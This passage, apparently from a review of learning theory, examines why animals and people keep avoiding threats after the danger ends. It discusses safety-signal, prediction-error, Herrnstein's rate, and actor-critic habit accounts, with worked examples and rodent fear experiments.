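A defender of the safety theory can accept this and reply, like the McAllisters, that the rat may fear the whole box, not just the warning signal. That makes the theory less of an alternative to the hidden-fear explanation, although the two still differ on where the reward comes from. Fernando and colleagues also changed the value of the safety signal, and their results suggested that the signal had been strengthening a habit.

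If the shocks stop permanently, avoidance should, according to this theory, continue until the animal no longer regards the place as dangerous, because a safety signal then no longer reinforces the response. A distinctive safety signal should prolong responding, and removing it should make the animal stop sooner.

### Testing safety signals in people

Fisher and Urcelay tested whether safety signals reward avoidance in people. Participants saw striped patterns on a screen. Stripes at one angle warned of an unpleasant picture, and stripes at right angles to those did not. Pressing the space bar at the right time prevented the picture and produced the safety signal, a colored shape shown for three seconds.

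In the test, the unpleasant picture no longer appeared, but nobody told the participants this. They saw two new patterns with stripes halfway between the training angles, so it was unclear whether either was dangerous. In the first experiment, with 72 people online, pressing produced the safety signal during one pattern and nothing during the other. Participants pressed more when pressing produced the signal. A laboratory version with 41 people and a loud tone in place of the picture gave the same result.

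People might press just to make something appear, so the other experiments compared the safety signal with a new shape. When the new shape differed only in color, 55 participants pressed equally for both. When it differed in color and form, another 74 participants pressed more for the trained signal, producing it 4.3 times on average, compared with 3.6 for the new one. Fisher and Urcelay think the shape that differed only in color had acquired some of the trained signal's value. They cite an experiment in which pigeons pressed a pedal less the more its safety tone differed from the training tone. This explanation is reasonable, but the trained signal's advantage over a clearly different shape was small.

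In the last experiment, 54 people saw both patterns at once and chose between them with a mouse click, a response they had not used in training. The preference for the trained signal fell just short of statistical significance over all eight trials. It was significant in the first four, but Fisher and Urcelay chose to analyze those separately after seeing that responding had dropped in the later trials.

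The participants might also have pressed because they reasoned that a pattern followed by a safety signal must be dangerous. In the last experiment, Fisher and Urcelay asked how likely each pattern was to lead to the unpleasant picture. The ratings were 5.4 for the pattern with the trained signal and 5.0 for the other, which is not a reliable difference. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that safety signals can reward avoidance in people, but they do not establish that this happens without fear, because Fisher and Urcelay did not measure fear physiologically.

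### Relief as a prediction error

Relief is the pleasant feeling that comes when an expected harm does not occur. Because it depends on the expectation, the absence of shock brings relief in the shuttle box but not in the kennel. Many researchers now describe relief as a prediction error, the difference between what an animal expected and what happened. If a shock has a value of −10 and the dog considers it 80 percent likely, the dog expects a value of −8. When no shock comes, the outcome is 0, which is 8 better than expected. If the dog had considered the shock only 5 percent likely, the outcome would be 0.5 better than expected.

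Outcomes that are better than expected trigger bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. Badarnee and colleagues report that during avoidance learning, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, is strongest when the animal receives feedback from its response. Experimenters have improved or impaired avoidance by manipulating these signals. *The Role of Dopamine in the Context of Aversive Stimuli* reports that rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain before or after training also makes animals learn avoidance better. This is weaker support, because stimulation at those times might improve memory in general rather than substitute for relief.

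A model that Rescorla and Allan Wagner developed shows what prediction errors might do to fear. In its simplest form, the change in what a stimulus predicts on each trial is

ΔV = a(λ − ΣV),

where ΣV is the total prediction from all the stimuli present, λ is what actually happens (1 for shock, 0 for no shock), and a is the learning rate. Suppose the warning signal predicts shock with a strength of 1, the feedback from a new response predicts nothing, and a is 0.2 for both. When the first response prevents the shock, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The warning signal falls to 0.8 and the feedback to −0.2, so together they predict 0.6. After the next success they are at 0.68 and −0.32, which makes 0.36.

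As the successes continue, the warning signal settles at 0.5 and the feedback at −0.5. Together they predict no shock, so the error is zero and learning stops. The warning signal alone still predicts shock at half its original strength, and the feedback protects this remaining fear from extinction, much as Soltysik supposed. Preventing the response would reveal the fear again, because the warning signal would then occur without the feedback.

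In the example, relief shrinks from 1 to 0.6 to 0.36 and eventually to nothing. According to Fisher and Urcelay, people in earlier studies also reported more relief after avoiding a shock early in training than later. This is a problem for the idea that relief keeps avoidance going, because a well-trained person should feel hardly any.

One answer is that the animal needs relief to learn the response but not to keep it. A prediction error of zero changes nothing, so a strong response stays strong. Earlier learning would then sustain the late responses. Badarnee and colleagues suggest instead that in some mental disorders avoidance keeps producing relief however often the harm fails to occur. Fisher and Urcelay mention a finding that fits this suggestion: people with panic disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder report more relief than healthy people. But greater relief could also mean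 that the patients had expected the harm more strongly.

On a prediction-error account, if the shocks stop for good, nothing changes as long as the animal responds every time, because the feedback from responding already predicts safety. If the animal fails to respond, the warning signal occurs without shock or feedback, and the remaining fear begins to extinguish.

### Herrnstein's alternative

The American psychologist Richard Herrnstein argued in 1969 that a theory of avoidance does not need to include fear. In his view, animals repeat a response because it lowers the rate of shock, and that reduction is enough to reinforce it.

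His main support came from Sidman's unsignaled avoidance. On one such schedule, a rat that does nothing receives a shock every 5 seconds. Each press of a lever postpones the next shock for 20 seconds, so a rat that never waits longer than that between presses receives none. But defenders of two-factor theory could treat the passage of time as a warning signal.

Herrnstein and Philip Hineline designed an experiment to rule this out. *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction* (1966) describes how they gave rats shocks at random times, so that the rats could not use the passage of time to predict the next one. Pressing a lever lowered the overall rate of shock but did not guarantee any safe period. The rats learned to press, some quickly and some gradually, and they pressed more when pressing reduced the rate by more.

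Herrnstein and Hineline then changed the procedure so that pressing had no effect on the shocks. Some rats continued for as many as 20,000 presses, and the rats that persisted longest were those for which pressing had reduced the shock rate least. This makes sense if a rat has to detect the change from the shocks themselves, because the failure of pressing would be much harder to notice if it had cut the rate from six shocks a minute to five than if it had cut it from six to one. But these rats were still receiving shocks, so their persistence is not an example of avoidance that outlasts the threat.

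Critics doubted that a rate could reinforce anything, because a rate is an average over many minutes, whereas a reward normally follows a particular response. Hineline himself reported in 1970 that rats pressed to delay a shock even when pressing did not reduce the number of shocks, so a lower overall rate cannot be the only reinforcement. A defender of the rate account can reply that an animal may give more weight to shocks in the next few seconds than to those later in the hour.

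The random schedule doesn't rule out fear, either. Shocks were less frequent after a press than without one, so the feel of pressing could have become a safety signal and reduced the rat's fear of the box. Herrnstein replied that nobody had observed this fear, and that adding it to the explanation predicted nothing beyond what the shock rate already predicted. His objection is fair when the fear is inferred from the pressing alone, but it would not hold if an independent measurement showed fear falling after each press.

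If the shocks stop for good, pressing no longer lowers their rate, and Herrnstein's account predicts that the rat will stop pressing once it has experienced this change. A rat that had already been avoiding every shock would notice no difference and could continue for a long time. But most rats on Sidman's schedule occasionally wait too long, so they can learn that waiting has become safe. In an experiment with three rats, all of them stopped pressing within a single four-hour session on each schedule they had learned. They persisted longer when a noise had warned them of each shock. The shock rate alone does not explain that difference, unless the noise had helped them avoid shocks so reliably that they seldom waited long enough to learn what would happen.

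## The view that avoidance becomes a habit

A driver who once got a speeding fine at a corner may brake there for years, even after the council removes the camera. In the first few weeks the corner probably made the driver uneasy, and slowing down brought some relief. Now the sight of the corner is enough to make the driver brake, without feeling uneasy or thinking about fines.

On the habit view, an animal needs fear to learn an avoidance response such as jumping, because relief from fear rewards the first few jumps. With repetition, the warning signal comes to trigger the jump directly. The animal then jumps whether or not it is still afraid and regardless of what would happen if it stayed, and any fear it still feels no longer causes the jump.

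*The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* separates freezing, avoidance as a chosen action and avoidance as a habit, and assigns each to its own brain circuit. If this is right, damage to the amygdala, a brain region important for conditioned fear, could prevent an animal from learning avoidance but spare an avoidance response it had already practiced.

### Rachman's criticism of two-factor theory

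According to two-factor theory, fear causes avoidance, so the two should rise and fall together. In the 1970s, the clinical psychologists Stanley Rachman and Ray Hodgson argued that they often do not. A nervous flyer may board the plane anyway, and someone who has taken the stairs for twenty years may keep avoiding elevators after the fear of them has gone.

In 1976 Rachman argued that psychologists should give up Mowrer's two-factor theory and look for alternatives. A person who keeps taking the stairs after losing their fear of lifts is a problem for the theory, because fear is the only thing in it that keeps avoidance going. A nervous flyer who still boards the plane is less of a problem, because a strong reason to travel can outweigh fear.

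Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, part of a textbook's study material, describes a reply from the theory's defenders. They accept that the strength of avoidance does not correlate with overt fear, but argue that fear may be better understood as a central state or an expectation than as sweating or a racing heart. This is reasonable up to a point, since a person can be afraid without sweating. But if fear means an expectation of harm, the theory becomes hard to distinguish from Lovibond's.

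Rachman's criticism did not explain what sustains avoidance when fear is absent. Habit is one possible explanation, but the term must mean more than "behavior that persists".

### Dickinson's distinction between actions and habits

That definition comes from the British psychologist Anthony Dickinson's work on rats that pressed a lever for food. A goal-directed action depends on the animal's knowledge that the response produces a certain outcome and on how much that outcome matters to it now. A habit is a response that a stimulus triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

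A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks like one that presses for the food, so researchers tell them apart by outcome revaluation. They make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat it away from the lever and then making the rat ill. They return the rat to the lever and give it no food, so that it cannot learn anything new about pressing. If the rat presses less, it was acting for the food. Rats usually press less after limited training, but after long training they often press about as much as before.

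According to *Examining the effect of stress on the flexible updating of avoidance responses*, the habitual system may take over once an animal or person has learned what a response achieves and has repeated it. This is often useful, because a habit is fast and takes little mental effort.

Dickinson proposed, more specifically, that a habit forms because the rat's rates of pressing and of getting food stop varying. Early in training, the rat presses more at some times than at others and gets more food when it presses more, so it experiences the connection between pressing and food. An overtrained rat presses and gets food at steady rates, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less. Dickinson pointed out that even limited training favors habits if the food depends only weakly on how fast the rat presses.

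Klossek and colleagues later found support for this idea in people who performed two actions, each of which produced a different video clip. One group could choose between the actions during training, and the other had only one available at a time. After watching one clip until they were tired of it, participants who had trained with a choice preferred the action that produced the other clip, whereas those who had trained without one chose both actions equally. Both groups had performed each action equally often during training, so practice alone could not explain the difference.

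If Dickinson is right, successful avoidance should be especially likely to become a habit. Solomon and Wynne's typical dog experienced both shock and safety only in its first dozen trials. After that it always jumped and was always safe, so it no longer experienced the difference jumping made.

Seligman and Johnston drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In their expectancy theory, the untested expectation of a shock continues to guide the dog, whereas in Dickinson's account the dog gradually stops using what it once knew about the outcome. Both theories predict that the dog will keep jumping after the shock generator is off. Their predictions differ if an experimenter makes the shock harmless in another setting and then returns the dog to the shuttle box. A dog that jumps because it expects a painful shock should then jump less, but a dog that jumps out of habit should keep jumping.

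*Pain, decisions, and actions* suggests that challenging exaggerated beliefs about pain may help people who avoid movement because of them, but that habitual avoidance might continue even after doctors have treated the pain successfully.

### Maia's actor-critic model

Dickinson's definition explains what a habit is, but not how fear could produce a habit and then disappear. In 2010, Tiago Maia argued that a learning algorithm called the actor-critic shows how this could happen. Computer scientists developed the algorithm in the early 1980s, and versions of its critic are still used to train AI.

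The algorithm has two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic learns how good or bad each situation is, counting what is likely to follow as well as what is happening now. A warning signal that leads to shock gets a negative value, which in this model represents conditioned fear. The actor stores a preference for each available response in each situation, and these preferences determine what the animal does.

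Both parts learn from the same prediction error:

δ = r + V(next) − V(present)

Here r is the reward or punishment that the animal receives on this step, V(next) is the value of the situation it has just entered, and V(present) is the value of the one it has just left. A positive δ means that things turned out better than the critic had predicted. The critic then raises the value of the situation that the animal left, and the actor strengthens the response that the animal made there. A negative δ has the opposite effects. (Many versions multiply V(next) by a number slightly below 1, so that distant outcomes count for less.)

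Mowrer's two factors fit easily into this scheme. The critic learns that the signal is bad, which corresponds to Pavlovian fear conditioning. When the dog jumps from a bad situation into a neutral one, δ is positive, which corresponds to the relief that reinforces the jump. Maia argued that the model therefore explains what two-factor theory explains, in much the same way.

Some evidence suggests that the brain separates the two kinds of learning. According to *Safety out of control*, researchers usually place the critic in the ventral striatum, deep in the front of the brain, and tentatively place the actor in the dorsal striatum above it. When a drug blocks D2 receptors, one type of dopamine receptor, animals can still learn to fear a warning signal but have trouble learning to avoid the shock. We would expect this if the drug interfered with the actor and spared the critic.

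In Mowrer's two-factor theory, a jump that brings no relief goes unrewarded, so it should gradually weaken. In Maia's actor-critic model, such a jump produces a prediction error of zero, which leaves the response as strong as before. The response weakens only if its result is worse than the critic predicted.

### A worked example

Suppose the critic's value for the warning signal is −1 after a few shocks. The dog can jump or stay, and it starts with a preference of 0 for each. Jumping has no penalty and leads to safety, which has a value of 0. The critic's learning rate is 0.2, so the value of the signal changes by a fifth of each error.

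On the first jump,

δ = 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1.

The value of the signal rises from −1 to −0.8. The actor adds the whole error to the preference for jumping, which becomes 1. On the second jump the error is 0.8, so the value rises to −0.64 and the preference to 1.8. After n jumps, the value of the signal is −0.8ⁿ, and the preference for jumping is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ = 5(1 − 0.8ⁿ),

which approaches 5.

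A common rule called softmax turns preferences into probabilities. With two choices, the chance of jumping is

e^J / (e^J + e^S),

where J is the preference for jumping and S is the preference for staying.

| Jumps so far | Value of the warning signal | Preference for jumping | Chance of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 5 | −0.33 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 10 | −0.11 | 4.46 | 99% |
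| 20 | −0.01 | 4.94 | 99% |

By the twentieth jump, the dog has almost no fear of the signal but still jumps almost every time. The relief it felt after earlier jumps built up a preference for jumping, and that preference remains after the relief has stopped.

If the experimenter now turns off the shock, a dog that keeps jumping notices no change. On the rare trials when it stays, no shock comes, but the signal was already worth only −0.01, so the error is 0.01 and the preference for staying rises by that amount. Even over many more such trials, the errors could not total more than about 0.06, because they would stop once the signal's value reached zero. The dog therefore learns practically nothing from finding out that staying is safe.

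If the dog had stayed on the first trial and received no shock, the error would have been 1, and its preference for staying would have risen as much as its preference for jumping rises after a first jump.

The model also explains why a response trained with food is easier to extinguish than avoidance. If a rat with the same learning rate learns to press a lever for a pellet worth 1, the value of the situation rises from 0 to 1 and the preference for pressing reaches 5. When the pellets stop, the first unrewarded press produces an error of −1. If the rat keeps pressing, the errors eventually add up to −5 and erase the preference. The dog in the shuttle box has no such errors because it still gets the safety it has come to expect.

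The dog's jumping now meets Dickinson's definition of a habit. If the experimenter weakened the shock until it was barely unpleasant, a dog that compared the likely results of jumping and staying would have less reason to jump. But the actor stores only a preference of about 5 and no record of what the jump prevents, so the chance of jumping stays at 99 percent until the dog has new experience in the box.

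Preventing the response should help only if the experimenter does it early. Suppose a dog held in place by a barrier learns about staying as if it had chosen to stay. After three jumps, its preference for jumping is 2.44 and the signal is worth about −0.51. If the dog then has to stay through many unshocked trials, its preference for staying approaches 2.56, and its chance of jumping once the barrier is gone falls to about 47 percent. After ten jumps, so little fear remains that the same treatment still leaves the chance of jumping at 98 percent. If the dog learns nothing about staying when it has no choice, response prevention removes its fear but doesn't change its preference.

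### Why a small cost makes avoidance fade

The example left out the effort of jumping. Suppose the effort of each jump has a value of −0.05, which makes it a twentieth as bad as the shock. The first jump now produces an error of 0.95 instead of 1. The value of the signal settles at −0.05, because the signal is now followed by a slightly tiresome jump. The preference for jumping approaches 4.75, which still gives the dog about a 99 percent chance of jumping.

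If the dog never failed to jump, its preference would remain at 4.75, because the critic already predicts the cost and the errors are zero. The decline starts with the occasional failure. When the dog stays and no shock comes,

δ = 0 + 0 − (−0.05) = 0.05,

so the preference for staying rises by 0.05 and the value of the signal rises to −0.04. The next jump costs slightly more than the critic predicts, and its error is −0.05 − (−0.04) = −0.01. Over the next several jumps, these small disappointments take another 0.05 off the preference for jumping. Each failure therefore narrows the gap between the two preferences by about 0.1.

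At first the dog fails to jump on fewer than one trial in a hundred, so the gap narrows very slowly. As it narrows, the dog fails more often and the decline speeds up. With these numbers, the chance of jumping takes a little over 1,000 trials on average to fall from 99 to 95 percent, then about 250 more to fall to 50 percent. In the version with no penalty for jumping, avoidance would never fade, because staying is no better than jumping.

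On the habit view, avoidance can eventually stop, but an effortless response should last much longer than a tiring one, even if both have protected the animal equally well. Avoidance driven by an expectation of shock should also stop sooner when the response is tiring, so this prediction alone does not favor the habit view.

### The simulations and the rodents

Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues (2008) simulated avoidance with a more detailed model of this general kind in *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning*. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, a 2018 article with Moutoussis as first author, describes the model alongside the rodents that kept crossing after the shocks ended but had stopped by trial 270.

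The model divides each trial into short steps. A light comes on at the first step, and an animal that does nothing is shocked at the sixth. Before then, it can jump to a safe side, which carries a small penalty. To reproduce the experiment, the simulation first gave the animal shocks that it could not avoid. The negative value of the sixth step spread backward until even the first step had a negative value. The simulation then made jumping possible and switched off the shock at the same time.

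The simulated animal quickly learned to jump from the first step, although jumping no longer prevented anything. This matches the rodents' improvement over the first 20 trials. It follows from the prediction error, because each jump took the animal from a bad situation to a safe one. The resulting relief let the animal keep learning without a shock.

The steps also explain why animals respond much earlier than they have to, which the simpler example cannot. Suppose a dog has jumped from the first step so often that this step is worth only −0.01, but it has hardly ever reached the second step, which is still worth −1. If the dog waits, it moves from −0.01 to −1, so the error is about −0.99. This sharply reduces its preference for waiting and makes the first step frightening again. On the next trial, the dog is likely to jump promptly and feel relief. This is the cycle Solomon and Wynne thought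 they saw in their dogs.

The more detailed model is therefore only partly a habit theory. The dog can jump calmly at the start of the signal, but later moments of the signal keep their bad value because the dog seldom reaches them. This is close to the principle of anxiety conservation. The model also predicts that fear will return if an experimenter blocks the response, because the dog then has to go through those later moments. The two-situation example has no stored fear that could return, so the sudden freezing of trained rodents when they cannot respond supports the more detailed model.

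Avoidance eventually fades in the simulation because the animal makes mistakes. Sometimes it jumps a few seconds late and finds nothing wrong at the third step. It learns that the third step is less bad than it expected, so it waits that long more often and starts to learn about the fourth. Its jumps come later and later until it stops jumping. The rodents followed the same course.

The match is encouraging, but the number of trials is not strong evidence, because it depends on quantities that nobody measured in the animals. In the two-choice example, the chance of jumping takes about 1,300 trials to fall to half when the penalty for a jump is 0.05, but about 300 when the penalty is 0.15. A modeler could match many different rates of decline by choosing the penalty and the learning rate. The order of events is better evidence, especially the improvement after the last shock.

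Moutoussis and colleagues also simulated exposure therapy combined with response prevention, in which the simulated animal had to stay until the end of the trial and received no shock. The treatment had to remove only enough of the bad value from the later steps for the animal to start delaying its jumps. The animal could then unlearn the rest by itself.

The 2018 article identifies a difficulty in extending the model from rodents to patients. In the model, avoidance can slow the loss of fear but cannot increase fear, whereas many people become more anxious and avoid more as their disorder develops, without suffering the harm they fear. The article shows that the same problem arises for any learner that updates its beliefs consistently. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that coffee shops are safe for her, and that if they are not, people will mock her on half of her visits.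 After one visit without mockery, her estimate should rise to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 18 percent. After five such visits, it should be about 78 percent.

The article suggests that some people treat a harmless visit as a narrow escape. If the woman felt anxious in the coffee shop, she may conclude that something terrible nearly happened and become more convinced of the danger. This plausibly explains why avoidance can grow, but it relies on how she interprets the visit. A habit could explain why she continues to avoid coffee shops but not why she becomes more convinced that they are dangerous.

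### Lever pressing in two strains of rats

*Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* (Myers, Smith and colleagues, 2014) applied an actor-critic model to a slower task. A tone sounded for a minute before a series of shocks began, and a rat could prevent the shocks by pressing a lever. Ordinary Sprague-Dawley rats learned this gradually and stopped pressing fairly soon after the shocks ended. Wistar Kyoto rats, an inbred strain used to study vulnerability to anxiety, learned faster and kept pressing for much longer.

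The simulated rats had 100 possible responses, only one of which was pressing the lever. A shock was worth −4 and a press −0.2, the same 20-to-1 ratio as in the worked example. After 12 training sessions of 20 trials each, the simulation ran 12 more sessions without shocks. With one group of settings, the simulated rats learned to press and later stopped like the ordinary rats. To imitate the Wistar Kyoto rats, Myers and colleagues made the simulated rats explore less, removed their tendency to repeat their last response, and cut the critic's learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005.

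When Myers and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, the critic's learning rate mainly affected how quickly avoidance extinguished. A slow critic, like the one in the simulated Wistar Kyoto rats, takes longer to learn that the tone has become harmless, so each press continues to bring relief. The simulated rats therefore seem to persist largely because their fear lasts, and an actor-critic model can produce persistent avoidance without a habit that outlasts fear. Finding out whether the real rats persist for the same reason would require measuring their fear.

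Myers and colleagues also used a different rule for the actor. In the worked example, the whole error goes into the preference and stays there. In their model, the change in preference is

0.005 × (δ − current preference).

When the error is zero, the preference shrinks by half a percent each time the animal makes the response, so it halves after about 139 repetitions. Maia's explanation depends on preferences staying constant when nothing unexpected happens, and even this small decay is enough to undermine it over a few hundred trials.

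The ordinary rats also avoided less on the first few trials of each session than they had at the end of the previous one, then recovered. This "warm-up" occurred even in sessions without shocks. A simple habit would not explain it, because if the tone triggered pressing directly, a well-trained rat should press on the first trial. In the model, warm-up comes from the rats' tendency to repeat recent behavior, so a rat that has spent two days grooming and resting in its cage takes a few trials to switch to pressing. Myers and colleagues predicted that shortening the gap between sessions from 48 to 24 hours would not remove the effect. They tested eight rats of each strain and found that the ordinary rats still showed warm-up, while the Wistar Kyoto rats again showed none.

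### Where the model may fail

The worked example assumes that safety is worth zero. But if the dog has come to like the safe side, or a signal it hears there, jumping leads to something worth more than zero. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* suggests that a light marking the safe period between trials may become a reward, and that rats may stop avoiding sooner when experimenters remove the light along with the shock.

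Dopamine measurements suggest the same conclusion. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* reports that dopamine begins to rise at the warning signal on trials when the animal goes on to avoid the shock. If the signal had merely stopped being bad, it should produce no prediction error and so no rise. The rise suggests that the signal has come to predict something good. If so, avoidance may still depend on the prospect of safety after fear has faded, as the safety-signal theory holds.

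Punishment is a more serious problem, because even a habit that ignores the value of its old outcome should weaken when the response has a new and painful result. If the dog that has jumped 20 times now receives a shock worth −1 for jumping, the first punished jump produces an error of about −0.99. Ten punished jumps lower the chance of jumping from 99 to about 63 percent, and any trial on which the dog stays without being shocked lowers it further. Yet most of Solomon's dogs kept jumping when he punished them for it.

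The model also leaves out inborn defenses, as *Safety out of control* points out. The model treats jumping, freezing and grooming as equally available responses, among which the animal learns to choose. But a frightened animal already has strong tendencies, and these can override what it learns. In one experiment, squirrel monkeys pulled at a leash attached to their collars when they were shocked, and kept pulling even though this brought the next shock sooner. If shock makes dogs inclined to leap away, this might explain why punishment failed to stop Solomon's dogs from jumping, but they would then be jumping out of fear or pain rather than habit.

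*Safety out of control* adds that actor-critic models have not fully taken account of whether an animal believes it can control the shock. Dogs given inescapable shocks in one place are later slow to escape or avoid shocks in another place where they can. The simple model cannot carry over the lesson that responding is useless, because it stores values for particular situations and preferences for particular responses, and the new place is a new situation.

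Some drug evidence also fits poorly with the habit view. Researchers associate habits with the dorsolateral striatum, so a drug that interferes with this area should disrupt a well-practiced avoidance response. But *Safety out of control* describes an experiment in which blocking D2 receptors there after training did not disrupt the response. Blocking them in the shell of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, suppressed avoidance almost at once. The shell helps control inborn defensive behavior, so the trained response may have depended on the animal's defensive state. The result does not rule out a habit, since the drug might have prevented the animals from carrying it out by making them freeze.

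In the simple actor-critic model, every response is a habit from the first trial, because the actor selects responses without predicting their outcomes. The model therefore cannot explain how avoidance could begin as a goal-directed action and later become a habit. To explain that change, a modeler has to add another system that predicts the outcome of each response, and a rule for which system controls behavior.

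Direct tests of habit have given mixed results. Fernando and colleagues found that rats' avoidance did not depend on the current value of its safety signal. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* attributes the greater persistence of overtrained rats to fear and probably to goal-directed control. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people, including one that used overtrained avoidance.

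## Does fear fade while avoidance stays strong?

Solomon and Wynne had only their impression that the dogs grew calmer. In the early 1960s, experimenters began measuring fear in rats at successive stages of avoidance training.

### Fear after 1, 3, 9 and 27 avoidances

Leon Kamin, who had worked with Solomon on the dog experiments, ran the classic experiment with Brimer and Black and reported it in *Conditioned suppression as a monitor of fear...* (1963). They taught rats to press a lever for food. They then moved the rats to a shuttle box, where a sound warned of shock, and trained separate groups until they had avoided the shock on 1, 3, 9 or 27 trials in a row. Afterward, they returned the rats to the lever and measured how much the sound suppressed their pressing.

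The design needs a separate group of rats for each stage because each time the sound plays at the lever without a shock, the rat's fear may extinguish a little. A rat tested after three avoidances might therefore be less afraid after nine than a rat that had not been tested before.

The sound interrupted pressing more in rats trained until they avoided nine shocks in a row than in rats trained to one, three or 27. The rats trained to 27 were avoiding shocks most reliably, yet they were less afraid than those trained to nine. The sound still reduced their pressing, so their fear had not reached zero.

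The early rise probably reflects the number of shocks. Solomon and Wynne's typical dog had received four shocks by its first avoidance, on trial 5. Its last shock came on trial 12, so by its ninth avoidance in a row, on trial 21, it had received at most eleven. By its 27th in a row, on trial 39, it would have had no more shocks but 18 more trials with the signal and no shock. Fear should therefore grow while the animal is still being shocked and shrink once it avoids every shock.

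A rat that failed to avoid after twenty avoidances in a row received another shock and had to start its count again. Rats trained to 27 avoidances in a row may therefore have received more shocks than rats trained to nine. More shocks should have made them more afraid, which makes the decline in fear more convincing.

The experiment supports the modest claim that fear falls while avoidance stays strong, but 27 avoidances are too few to show whether fear would eventually disappear or level off. In the worked example of the actor-critic model, where the critic corrects a fifth of its error on each trial, fear would be at 13 percent of its starting level after nine avoidances and at 0.2 percent after 27. If the critic corrected only a twentieth of its error, fear would be at 63 percent after nine and 25 percent after 27. A rat with 25 percent of its fear left could be on its way to losing all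 of it, or it could be close to a level where its fear would stay, as in the Rescorla-Wagner example, where feedback from the response protects half of the original fear.

### Control over the shock, or feedback from the response

The obvious explanation for the decline in fear is ordinary extinction. The rat keeps encountering the signal without a shock, so it stops being afraid. If so, it should not matter whether the rat itself prevented the shock.

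Mark Starr and the American psychologist Susan Mineka tested this in *Determinants of fear over the course of avoidance learning* (1977). They trained "master" rats to avoid shock and gave each one a "yoked" partner that received the same signals and shocks but could not control them. When a master crossed in time, the signal stopped for both rats and neither received a shock. Starr and Mineka then measured how much the signal interrupted each rat's pressing for food.

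The masters' fear declined after long training, as in the 1963 experiment, but their partners' fear did not decline in the same way. Simple extinction cannot explain this difference, because the partners had been exposed to the signal just as often and for just as long, with just as few shocks.

The masters had control over the shock, and animals may find a threat less frightening when they can do something about it. But the masters also had better information, because a rat that has just crossed knows from its own movement that the trial is over, while its yoked partner can tell only from the end of the signal. To separate the two explanations, Starr and Mineka gave some yoked rats an extra, distinctive stimulus when the master responded. These rats still had no control, but the stimulus signaled that they were safe for a while, and their fear declined too.

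Cook, Mineka and Trumble returned to the question in *The role of response-produced and exteroceptive feedback in the attenuation of fear over the course of avoidance learning* (1987), comparing the feedback a rat gets from making the response with feedback from an external stimulus. Their results also suggested that feedback is a large part of what control provides.

Yoked designs have a weakness, which Russell Church described in 1964. A master that is very sensitive to shock may learn quickly and so receive few shocks, while a less sensitive one receives more. The shocks a master receives therefore depend on its own sensitivity, but its partner receives the same shocks regardless of how sensitive the partner is. As a result, the two groups could differ on average even if control had no effect. This is a reason for caution about the difference between masters and partners, but less so about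 the effect of feedback, which comes from comparing two sets of yoked rats.

Adding feedback reduced fear in the yoked rats. This result is hard to reconcile with the simple Rescorla-Wagner account, in which feedback protects fear from extinction and should therefore preserve it.

Timing may explain why. The Rescorla-Wagner formula treats the signal and the feedback as simultaneous, but the feedback comes as the signal ends. In a critic that learns from one moment to the next, the signal's value instead moves toward the value of whatever follows it. Suppose the shuttle box itself has become frightening, with a value of −0.5, and a safety stimulus temporarily raises this to 0. The signal starts at −1, and the critic corrects a twentieth of its error on each trial. After 27 trials without shock, the signal's value is about −0.25 if the safety stimulus follows it. If only the frightening box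 follows, the signal's value is about −0.63 and can never rise above −0.5. On this account, feedback makes the signal less frightening because what follows the signal is less frightening.

*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) does not clearly show fear fading while avoidance stays strong. Rats learned within two days of training to avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform when a tone sounded. In two of the three experiments, both these rats and their yoked partners, which could not avoid the shock, froze more during the tone on the second day than on the first. In the other experiment, the rats had received tone-shock pairings before avoidance training. Their freezing did not rise over the two days, but the rats that could avoid the shock froze more than those that could not.

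The rise in freezing is not surprising, since two days of training may correspond to the early part of the 1963 curve, where fear is still growing. The difference between avoiding and yoked rats is harder to reconcile with Starr and Mineka, because control over the shock should have made the avoiding rats less afraid. Control may reduce fear only after much longer training. Alternatively, the platform may make freezing a poor measure of fear, because a rat that has stepped onto it has finished its avoidance response and can freeze there until the tone ends.

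### Training beyond the point where fear falls

If fear drives avoidance, avoidance should weaken at some point after fear declines. The rat might respond more slowly, or it might fail to respond in time, receive a shock and become afraid again. An experiment that stops at 27 avoidances could end before this happens.

In *Dissociation between conditioned emotional response and extended avoidance performance* (1980), Mineka and Gino continued training rats past the stage at which the earlier experiments had found less fear. ("Conditioned emotional response" is another name for conditioned suppression.) The rats went on responding well, so the lower fear was not the first sign of failing avoidance.

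This is evidence against a close link between how afraid a rat is and how well it avoids. It is weaker evidence against anxiety conservation, which predicts that each animal will gradually respond more slowly, become afraid, and speed up again. If ten rats go through this cycle at different times, a few will be slow on any given trial and the rest fast, so their average will look steady. To rule out the cycle, an experimenter has to check whether slow trials tend to precede runs of fast ones in each rat's individual response times.

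*Fear of the Warning Signal during Overtraining of Avoidance* (1987), by Neuenschwander, Fabrigoule and Mackintosh, examined what happens to fear when overtraining continues, whereas Mineka and Gino had asked what happens to avoidance once fear is lower. They too found that the signal came to suppress other behavior less while avoidance persisted. This result from a separate laboratory matters because much of the earlier work on the decline had come from Mineka and colleagues.

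Even after overtraining, it is unclear whether any fear remains. The suppression ratio does not distinguish well between a small, permanent fear and one that is slowly fading. A rat may also show no visible reaction to a signal that still frightens it a little, because a hungry animal has good reason to keep pressing for food.

### Stress hormones

In *Plasma-corticosterone levels during active-avoidance learning in rats* (1973), Gary Coover, Holger Ursin and Seymour Levine used a measure that does not involve food or levers. They measured the blood level of corticosterone, a hormone that a rat's adrenal glands release under stress. The level was high early in avoidance training and lower once the rats had become good at avoiding.

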